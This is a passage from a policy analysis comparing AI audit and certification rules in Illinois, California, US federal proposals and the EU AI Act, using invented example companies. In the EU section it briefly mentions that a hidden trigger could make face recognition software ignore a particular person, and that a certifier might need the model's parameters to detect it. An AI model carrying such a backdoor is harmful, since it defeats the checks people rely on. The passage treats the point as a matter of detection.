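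When METR assessed Anthropic, it could say publicly how heavily its findings depended on the evidence that Anthropic had removed. Calder's auditor has no right to comment on the redactions once it sees them, and Calder may have bound it to confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor attest that the published summary is fair, but Calder's auditor does not have to.

### An exemption for smaller developers

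In the market for AI systems, the Act protects smaller developers by exempting them from the audit. It offers no subsidy, so developers that need an audit pay the full price. The exemption is easy to administer because it depends on revenue, which a company usually knows and can prove. The Act counts the revenue of affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the audit by putting its model in a small subsidiary. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents.

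The exemption addresses much of one objection from NetChoice (2026), an internet-industry trade association that asked the governor to veto the bill. NetChoice argued that startups suffer disproportionately from compliance costs that large companies can absorb, but a startup with revenue below $500 million does not have to pay for an audit. NetChoice also argued that investors will avoid companies that face unknown compliance costs. That reluctance could still affect a startup that expects its revenue to pass $500 million, and Latham & Watkins advises companies below the thresholds to monitor their growth.

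Revenue is a poor basis for the threshold because it measures neither danger nor wealth well. A laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers would escape the audit, even if investors had given it billions of dollars. Companies that train models on this scale are seldom poor. Illinois could have used training spending as an alternative test of size, which would have covered a rich laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

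Large developers must also pay a pro rata share of the state's costs of administering the Act. This levy does not pay for the audits. The fines for failing to have an audit are low for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the audit requirement can cover, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer with valuable secrets might prefer paying the fine to opening its records, although its customers and the public would probably find out.

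### Who could do the work

The trade groups objected most strongly to the lack of qualified auditors. NetChoice (2026) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wrote to the governor within three days of each other, and parts of their letters are almost identical. Both said that no "credible or standardized ecosystem" existed for such audits. NetChoice added that developers could be fined for failing to meet auditing standards that had not been written. CCIA wanted Illinois to study the matter first, as Virginia is doing. Virginia's law requires a state department to study the feasibility of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems, and the cost of overseeing them.

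NetChoice weakened its case in earlier testimony to a House committee by attacking a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child-safety risk, neither of which appears in the frontier-model provisions that became law. The complaint about standards is more serious. The NYU center replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage auditors to develop the necessary expertise and methods. The audit's modest scope supports this argument, because auditors already know how to check whether a company follows its written procedures, though they have less experience judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities was carried out as the developer promised in its framework.

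The reply explains less about how Illinois will keep out bad auditors. The Malackowskis point out that the state has created no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. California, by contrast, has chosen to register auditors without requiring developers to hire one. In Illinois, the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent, and it has little reason to prefer the most demanding candidate.

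Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to significantly shrink the pool of candidate auditors in the short term. Accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The Malackowskis, whose company could benefit from the demand, give a similar assessment. They also say that the Act forbids evaluators with research relationships to the developers, but it bans only financial interests. An evaluator that relies on a developer for free computing power would still need legal advice before accepting the job.

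The large accounting firms seem best placed to do the audits. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said it was widely expected that developers could use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. These firms can hire specialists and afford the security that developers will demand. A new audit firm would have to make the same investment to compete for very few clients, because the thresholds exempt small developers from compulsory audits. The Act does not specify whether one auditor may work for competing developers. If Calder's confidentiality terms barred its auditor from working for a rival, the rival would have even fewer firms to choose from.

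### Why the largest developers supported it

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI said in a Daily Herald column that it appreciated the chance to engage with Illinois policymakers as they shaped the bill. Both companies already invite outside evaluators, so a compulsory audit may cost them less than it costs a large rival that does not. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports another motive, a "de facto" national standard that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create. Illinois largely copied the Act's other duties from California and New York, and companies would rather follow three similar laws than three different ones.

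*Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reported critics' complaints of favouritism. The secrecy provisions suit large developers, but those companies' support does not prove that the law is weak. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU center. Illinois kept its requirement despite opposition from three trade groups, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress.

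Federal law could still replace the Illinois audit. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, although AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no sign of having taken a state to court. The Act lets developers follow a federal law instead if the Illinois agency finds that the federal law requires equivalent independent audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large frontier developers would hire them as auditors. Federal licensing would give developers a list of approved auditors and the government a way to remove bad ones, neither of which Illinois has provided.

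## California: a register of auditors and no duty to be audited

California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that are the first of their kind in the country, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling certain audits. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can earn the higher status of independent verification organisation (IVO). Under SB 813, no company needs an IVO or an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California (full text on GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Illinois requires Calder to pay for an audit every year, but California would let it sell the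 same model without one.

### Who has to register

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must register before it audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) pointed out that no statute required any. The final version also covers voluntary audits. California forbids discrimination in hiring, so if Larkfield sells its model there and asks for an audit of its safeguards against bias, the auditor will probably have to register. So will an auditor that checks whether Calder follows its safety framework, because California, like Illinois, makes the largest frontier developers follow the frameworks they publish. The law probably doesn't cover a test of whether a model can help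 build a weapon if the tester never looks at the company's controls.

The ban covers conducting such an audit as well as selling one, so auditors who work for free need to register too. METR, which took no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic, might have to register for some of its reviews.

Suppose Pellworth, an invented audit firm with six employees, wants to audit Larkfield in 2029. To register, it gives the agency its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Pellworth must assign competent staff to the audit, but the agency does not have to check their competence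 before issuing a registration number. Registering is closer to agreeing to follow certain rules than to getting a licence.

Those rules deal mainly with conflicts of interest. Pellworth may not audit Larkfield if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests and could cover a large consulting contract or free use of a developer's models. Pellworth also may not audit controls that it designed or operated for Larkfield. Reasonable pay from Larkfield does not count as a conflict. AB 1405 does not expressly forbid a fee that depends on the result, but the agency could treat one as an interest that impairs independence.

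Pellworth's report goes to Larkfield. It must include the results, supporting documentation, and ways to fix any deficiencies. It must also describe anything within the scope that Pellworth did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If Larkfield withheld its old test results, the report should record that. But Larkfield does not have to publish the report or send it to the state. This protects secrets well, since the agency cannot release a document it never received. It also means the agency will usually hear about a bad audit only if someone complains.

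Pellworth must keep documentation showing the basis of its results for at least ten years. This could be a problem for an auditor checking Calder's compliance in California and Illinois at the same time, because Illinois lets Calder restrict what the auditor copies and keeps. Detailed notes of each test might satisfy both states, unless Calder refused to let the notes leave its offices.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the auditor may not silence or punish an employee who does so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing Pellworth, it must explain its reasons in writing and give the firm a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines. It also sets no penalty for selling audits without registering, so the state would presumably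 have to rely on general laws against unfair business practices.

### The higher status

SB 813 reserves the title of IVO for auditors that the agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions that the assessed company doesn't control. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the outcome. It should also not depend on the company operationally, which may be difficult for evaluators that rely on developers for computing power.

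The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It has to consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and other conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Including cybersecurity helps auditees because it gives the state grounds to act against an IVO that lets attackers steal a client's secrets. AB 1405 has no equivalent for ordinary auditors, though it requires them to store sensitive evidence for ten years.

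Once a year, each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its standards and methods, and any changes in governance or funding relevant to its independence. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction in any published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. Illinois uses nearly the same wording for the audit reports that developers publish, but in California the auditor makes the redactions, and the documents concern its own methods. AB 1405 likewise lets Pellworth remove its trade secrets from the operating procedure it gives the agency. These rules protect auditors from their rivals but do little for the companies they examine.

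### The confidentiality rule that disappeared

The 2025 version of AB 1405 strictly protected auditees' confidential information. An auditor could disclose it only with the client's written permission or under one of seven exceptions. The exceptions let an auditor answer a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry, defend itself in a case the client had brought, submit to peer review, or make a disclosure that another law specifically permitted. An auditor could also share information with a prospective buyer of its practice under a nondisclosure agreement, or with another enrolled auditor as far as a professional consultation required. This last exception could have let one audit firm learn about another's clients.

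The law that Newsom signed contains no such rule. Larkfield will have to protect itself with a contract, and can sue for damages or for the misuse of trade secrets if Pellworth breaks it. But Larkfield loses the protection of a public duty, which the agency could have enforced by removing Pellworth from the register. The agency could still restore much of the rule, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further standards of professional conduct for auditors.

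The deletion is surprising because industry had asked for this protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups asked for a framework that affirmed auditors' "duty of confidentiality to protect proprietary information, trade secrets" and other business information. Accountants already have such a duty under their professional rules, so an accounting firm can offer Larkfield a safeguard that Pellworth can match only by contract.

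The bill still restricts auditors from taking jobs with the companies they audit, but less than it did. In 2025 it barred an auditor from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after completing the audit. Now an individual may not seek, negotiate or accept such a job while taking part in the audit, but can start talks the day after it ends. An auditor who hopes to work for Larkfield therefore still has a reason to please it. The auditor may also bring Larkfield knowledge of what other clients do, which a waiting period would have made a little less current.

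A 12-month rule still applies to people who move the other way, from a company to its auditor. The 2025 version barred an auditor from examining any company that had employed it in the previous year. The final version covers only individuals whose old job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A former Larkfield engineer who built the hiring model must wait a year before auditing it, but a former receptionist can start at once. The narrower rule seems more sensible because it excludes the people most likely to defend their own work without shrinking the supply of staff more than necessary.

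### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 imposes no duty to be audited, so the main legal incentive to get an audit is its possible use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Suppose a rejected applicant sues Larkfield for discrimination. Larkfield could cite its audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still find against it.

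This reward is modest and carries a risk. If Pellworth found a serious flaw and Larkfield ignored it, the applicant's lawyers would want the report as evidence that Larkfield knew. They might also ask for the documents behind the report, and Larkfield would then have to ask the court to seal any trade secrets in them. A company that expects an unfavourable result may prefer not to commission the audit.

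According to the Senate committee's analysis of AB 1405, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have created a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm from an AI system that a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" had certified. The state's Attorney General would have designated these organisations. A court would have had to presume there was no liability unless the person suing produced enough evidence to the contrary, instead of weighing the certificate with the other evidence.

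That protection would have created strong demand for certification, perhaps enough to pay for many new auditors. It would also have made lenient certifiers very valuable, because a company that bought an easy certificate would have gained an advantage over the people it harmed, who had no say in choosing the certifier. The final law gives auditors less business but developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

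The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a trade association of software companies, argues that even the weaker clause could make voluntary audits a practical necessity. If courts can consider an audit, companies may buy one in case they are sued. The letter also objects that the bill does not explain how a standard becomes "identified", and asks for a statement that neither the absence of an audit nor the failure to follow a standard could independently establish negligence, fault or liability.

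The law partly meets this request, since it creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard. It has no similar provision for companies that were never audited, so a plaintiff could point out that Larkfield's competitors had audits and Larkfield did not. Large developers can more easily afford an audit to guard against this argument than a company of forty people can, and neither law offers a subsidy.

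### Competition among auditors

Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, whereas California's AB 1405 requires the agency to charge auditors annual registration fees that do not exceed the reasonable cost of running the register. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year.

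If fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, the average fee would be $50,000. With only 20 auditors it would be $250,000, which might cause some of them to leave. A large accounting firm could easily pay either fee, but Pellworth might decide to stay out of California. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the agency made its estimate for an earlier version of the bill, the Legislature could pay part of the cost from the state budget, and nothing in AB 1405 prevents the agency from charging small firms less. Scaling the fee to an auditor's revenue would avoid most of the problem for small firms.

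AB 1405 also has easier rules for licensed accountants. They must register, but they are treated as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards. Audit reports that follow those standards are likewise treated as having the required contents, as long as they address the same subject matter. There is a good argument for this, because accountants already answer to a licensing board that can discipline them, and a second set of rules would add cost without much benefit.

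However, the exemption is wider than that argument supports. The independence rules include any professional standards the agency adopts later, so Pellworth would have to follow new standards on AI audits that an accounting firm could ignore. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board knows how to judge an accountant's independence but may know little about testing an AI model. A small firm of machine-learning specialists gets none of these advantages unless it obtains an accounting permit.

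SB 813 affects competition differently, through the working groups that the agency must convene to help identify standards and develop its criteria for IVOs. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers know how models fail, and rivals may stop one another from adding a rule that favors one company. But the companies also share an interest in audits that are cheap and reveal little. They will help decide who can become an IVO, even though IVOs may later assess them, and the law does not guarantee seats for small audit firms.

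Engineers could also reveal trade secrets in the meetings. One who argues that a certain test is useless may reveal that their company has tried it and how its model performed. SB 813 contains no confidentiality rules for the groups and no guidance on what competitors may discuss. The agency could address both problems by asking engineers to comment on written proposals and keeping unreleased models off the agenda. It must also consult startups where appropriate, which gives small developers some chance to object to standards that only a large company could meet.

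### Licensed verifiers in competition

California's laws resemble part of a broader proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They suggest that a government should set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. For hiring models, the outcome might be a maximum difference between the scores of equally qualified men and women. Each regulator could choose how to keep its clients within that limit.

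Competition is supposed to improve the methods. A regulator that found a cheaper or less intrusive test would win clients, and a company worried about its secrets could choose a regulator with better security. The government would need to know whether each regulator's clients were achieving the required outcomes, but not the best way to test a model. It would revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fell short.

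However, verifiers may compete on leniency. Larkfield wants to pass at low cost, and a verifier that asks fewer questions can offer a lower price and a better chance of passing. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this. That may work for hiring, where the government can measure scores every year. Oversight is much harder for catastrophic risk, because a lax verifier's clients could go years without a disaster and look as safe as everyone else's.

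An earlier draft of SB 813 came closer to this model. It would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have checked systems against the advanced standards. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, called the approach "market-based", with the state setting outcomes and accredited experts verifying whether AI systems achieved them. On August 24, 2026, legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards.

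The final version keeps competing verifiers but drops the requirement to buy verification and the common outcomes. The agency will also have trouble noticing lenient IVOs, because audit reports go to auditees and an IVO's annual report covers its methods and funding but not how many clients it passed. Unless the agency asks for more, it could not tell if one IVO had approved every client while another had rejected a third. A whistleblower might report outright misconduct, but those who benefit from an easy audit are unlikely to complain about it.

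A voluntary market does have one defence against lax verifiers. Companies often buy audits to convince customers, and a certificate from a verifier known to pass everyone is worth little. This defence works if customers can tell a strict verifier from a lax one. The IVOs' published methods may help a bank with its own AI experts do that, but they probably won't help a small employer choosing between Larkfield and a rival.

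### Whether the laws came too early

The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, so it represents companies likely to be audited and at least one likely auditor. OpenAI had endorsed the compulsory audit in Illinois, and its membership in the alliance does not show that it opposed the California bill.

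The alliance thinks it is too early for a state system for designating IVOs. California has not decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit of them should examine, yet it will soon begin choosing the verifiers. By approving some applicants, the agency could officially favour methods that later prove poor. The alliance would prefer companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems and run risk-management programmes. Its objection has some weight because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says, it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. This difficulty matters more for IVOs, which will assess the risks of AI systems, than for registered auditors who check a company's controls.

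The alliance also complains that SB 813 sets few firm qualifications. Applicants need not show a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or externally validated methods. The alliance would build on international standards bodies instead, and notes that one committee has already published more than 20 AI-related standards. Stricter qualifications would probably keep out some bad auditors, but they would also favour established firms, since new ones cannot have a long record. California could partly avoid this problem by having applicants audit a sample system and judging their work.

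Supporters reply that the market needs rules before it can mature. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told legislators that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. Oakland Privacy, another advocacy group, argued that a register would help businesses that had never commissioned an audit find an auditor. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, supporters of AB 1405 stressed that the bill did not require any company to be audited and only made auditors accountable.

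The supporters' strongest argument is in the Assembly committee's analysis. In their letter against AB 1405, trade groups objected that AI auditing lacked both standards and a way to hold auditors responsible for misconduct. The committee concluded that the lack of these was the main obstacle to compulsory audits. If legislators had accepted both the complaint that rules were missing and the objection to writing them, California could have waited indefinitely for rules. This argument supports a register and basic rules of conduct better than it supports IVO designation, which depends on methods that researchers are still developing.

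Another objection came from TechNet, one of the trade groups, which warned that developers could face incompatible definitions of good practice in different states. It pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept audits from elsewhere that meet its requirements, where practicable. If the agency accepts such audits readily, Calder may be able to use much of its Illinois audit in California.

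### National proposals

Virginia is still at the stage of studying IVOs, under a new law that DLA Piper identifies as SB 384.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is more ambitious and would create federally licensed IVOs. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences and set conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it timely access to staff and unredacted records. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, which auditors in Illinois do not have to do. The center would receive the results, so it could compare IVOs and spot any that were too lenient with their clients. This is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The bill is still a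 draft, and in September MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled.

Anthropic also published a proposal in June 2026. It would forbid evaluators from copying, retaining or disclosing confidential information, but leave them largely free to publish their concerns, including about whether a developer's redactions were appropriate. It also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, and support for new organisations that want to become evaluators. Such a subsidy would help firms like Pellworth, whereas California's fees will add to their costs.

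Meanwhile, the White House has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls and bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

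The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on December 3. The six companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They may therefore choose their auditors a month before deciding what the auditors will measure. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

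*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the accord for not defining who counts as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The firm Desai runs sells AI assurance and would benefit from formal qualifications, but Desai also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. California's conflict-of-interest rules would fill some of these gaps, but they do not take effect until 2029 and will cover an accord audit only if it examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

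## The EU AI Act: certifiers bound to secrecy and relief for small firms

California leaves the confidentiality of audits to private contracts. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, makes confidentiality a legal duty for everyone who helps apply it. Some systems also need approval from a notified body, a private or public certifier that a member state has authorized to check products against EU law. The makers of most high-risk systems, including Larkfield, may do this check themselves.

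### A later start

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

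One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver them by April 2025, and later by August 2025. The organisations missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

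These rules don't apply to a system that reaches the market before the start date that applies to it, unless its design later changes significantly. If Larkfield starts selling its model in the EU in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it can keep selling the model without complying. A startup that launches a similar model a month later has to comply from the first day. This favours established developers, although few AI companies leave a product unchanged for long. Makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

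### Which systems need a certifier

Larkfield's model is high-risk because employers use it to evaluate job applicants. To sell a new version in 2028, Larkfield will have to check its own procedures and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration that the model complies, and register it in an EU database. No outsider has to confirm any of this first. The same applies to AI for education, credit scoring and most other listed uses, although the Commission can later require certifiers for them.

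Biometrics is the exception. Suppose Kestrin, an invented company with sixty employees, sells software that recognises banned spectators on camera as they enter a stadium. Kestrin may check its own product only if it fully applies standards or specifications that the EU has recognised for this purpose. Until these exist, it must use a notified body. It can choose any that is qualified for such systems, and it pays the fee. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, its maker can't choose, because the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, acts as the notified body, as springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* shows.

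AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. If a medical scanner needs a certifier, the certifier also examines its AI. The omnibus makes clear that a manufacturer does not have to hire a certifier just because its product contains AI, but a manufacturer that relies on standards instead must apply ones that cover the AI requirements.

The omnibus also created a separate arrangement for large developers. If Calder built a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would be responsible for certifying it. The Commission would have to entrust the work to a notified body and could take the work away if the body performed poorly. Unlike in Illinois, Calder would pay a certifier that it apparently could not choose.

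### Certifying one product

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces the part of the Act that contains the procedure Kestrin must follow. Kestrin sends the certifier its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It also declares that it has not applied to another certifier for the same approval. The documents would be very useful to a rival because they explain how the software works, how Kestrin trained it, where the photographs came from, how staff labelled them, and how the software performed in tests.

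Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, sets out what happens next. The certifier gets full access to Kestrin's training and testing data, where relevant and as far as its work requires. Kestrin can provide this access remotely, so the photographs need not leave its servers. The certifier can ask for more tests if it finds the evidence insufficient, and it must run its own if it is not satisfied with Kestrin's.

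The certifier may examine the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to judge whether the system complies, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. EU law on trade secrets still applies to what it sees. In most cases the certifier probably won't need this access. For example, it can run face recognition software on photographs to measure how often it mistakes one face for another. But it might need the parameters to look for a hidden trigger that makes the software ignore a particular person, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

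A notified body can expect to see training data, which outside evaluators of frontier models rarely get to see. The Act does not specify who decides whether the certifier has exhausted other means, but the certifier has a strong position in a dispute over this because Kestrin cannot sell the system without a certificate.

If the system fails because of its training data, the certifier must explain what was wrong with the data, and Kestrin must retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the certificate lasts up to four years. During that time the certifier audits Kestrin periodically and may visit the places where it designs and tests its software. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the certifier's assessment, so Kestrin risks less by being candid than Calder does in Illinois.

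Article 45 requires a certifier to tell the other notified bodies about approvals it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. This makes it harder for Kestrin to hide a rejection when it applies to a more lenient certifier. Certifiers that handle the same types of system must also share relevant information about negative results, which may help them apply similar standards. Each exchange gives another organisation information about Kestrin, but all of these organisations have the same duty of secrecy.

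### The duty of secrecy

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and any other person or organisation involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers. They must keep the data secure and delete them when they no longer need them.

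The Act binds the staff of notified bodies to professional secrecy and requires the bodies to have written procedures to make sure that subcontractors keep secrets too. A notified body must also be independent of its client's competitors, so one owned by a rival of Kestrin could not certify Kestrin. An independent body could still certify both Kestrin and the rival. These rules give Kestrin more protection than a contract would. A notified body that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and could lose its designation.

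The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of Article 78, refers to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Secrecy is supposed to make sharing information easier. Article 78 still allows authorities and notified bodies to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. When police or border authorities use a system, extra limits apply to passing on information that could endanger security.

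A body that protects fundamental rights can also obtain documents. If an equality agency suspected that Larkfield's model disadvantaged women, it could ask the market surveillance authority for the documentation, and the authority would have to get it from Larkfield if necessary. The omnibus introduced this route through the authority, but the agency keeps any power it has under other laws to ask Larkfield directly. Article 78 also refers to exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which protect journalism and the disclosure of wrongdoing in the public interest. An employee could rely on these exceptions to leak proof that Kestrin had falsified its tests, but not to sell its code.

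### What the authorities may demand

A market surveillance authority can inspect Larkfield's documentation and data even though no certifier has seen them. For access to source code, the Act sets conditions much like those for a private certifier that wants access to the model. The authority can see the code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that tests and checks based on the documents and data were not enough.

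Calder can release a general-purpose model in the EU without a certificate or an examination by a notified body, but the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents Calder has supplied are insufficient to judge whether it complies, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and Article 78 binds them as well.

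METR lacked these powers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission decides when an evaluation takes place, what it covers and who does it. According to eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated text, fines for providers of general-purpose models go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with Calder's revenue, 3 percent would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the Act does not require the AI Office to evaluate any model, and Illinois will require an audit every year.

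The omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over applications that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system. It may use what it collects only to apply the Act. If the Office accuses Calder of breaking the law, Calder can see much of the file against it, but only on terms that protect other companies' business secrets. Those terms matter because a rival might have supplied some of the evidence.

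### Relief for small companies

The Act offers several kinds of relief to small and medium-sized companies, which the EU defines as those with fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. Larkfield and Kestrin could both qualify. The omnibus extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which exceed those limits but have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets.

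The European Commission's *Article 62* requires certification fees to take account of small companies' needs and fall in proportion to their size, market size and other indicators. The Act sets no scale for these reductions, and no public money covers them, so the certifier has to earn less from Kestrin or charge its larger clients more. Busy certifiers will be tempted to serve full-fee clients first. A public subsidy would avoid this problem at taxpayers' expense. The omnibus left Article 62 unchanged, so small mid-caps have no right to a reduction.

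*Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is the price list that BSI, a large British certification company, planned to use. It sets the application fee by the number of sites a company has, which is a rough measure of size. BSI collects the fee in advance and keeps it even if the application fails. That is a bigger risk for Kestrin, which has one product, than for a company with twenty.

Small companies can also use regulatory sandboxes free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a developer builds and tests a system under a plan agreed with an authority. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there, although it remains liable for any harm. It can ask for an exit report, which certifiers must take into account in its favour. A sandbox would give Kestrin free advice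 and some evidence for its certification. Each member state must have one running, alone or with others, by August 2, 2027, which is a year later than the Act originally required and four months before the biometric rules apply.

The simplified paperwork may help more companies, because even those that never need a certifier can use it. Small companies and small mid-caps can supply their technical documentation on a shorter form, which notified bodies must accept. Small companies without partner or linked enterprises can also simplify parts of their quality management system. Before the omnibus, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could do this. Larkfield would qualify now, but not if a larger company owned it. The Commission still has to write the form and the guidelines, so it is not clear how much work either will save.

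The last kind of relief is a lower cap on fines. For most violations, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, it is whichever is lower. If Larkfield had a turnover of €5 million, its cap would be €150,000. The omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for fines over practices that the Act bans outright. The cap still jumps when a company outgrows the rule, but this now happens at a larger size. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million has a cap of €4.5 million, which would rise to €15 million if the company grew slightly beyond the size limits.

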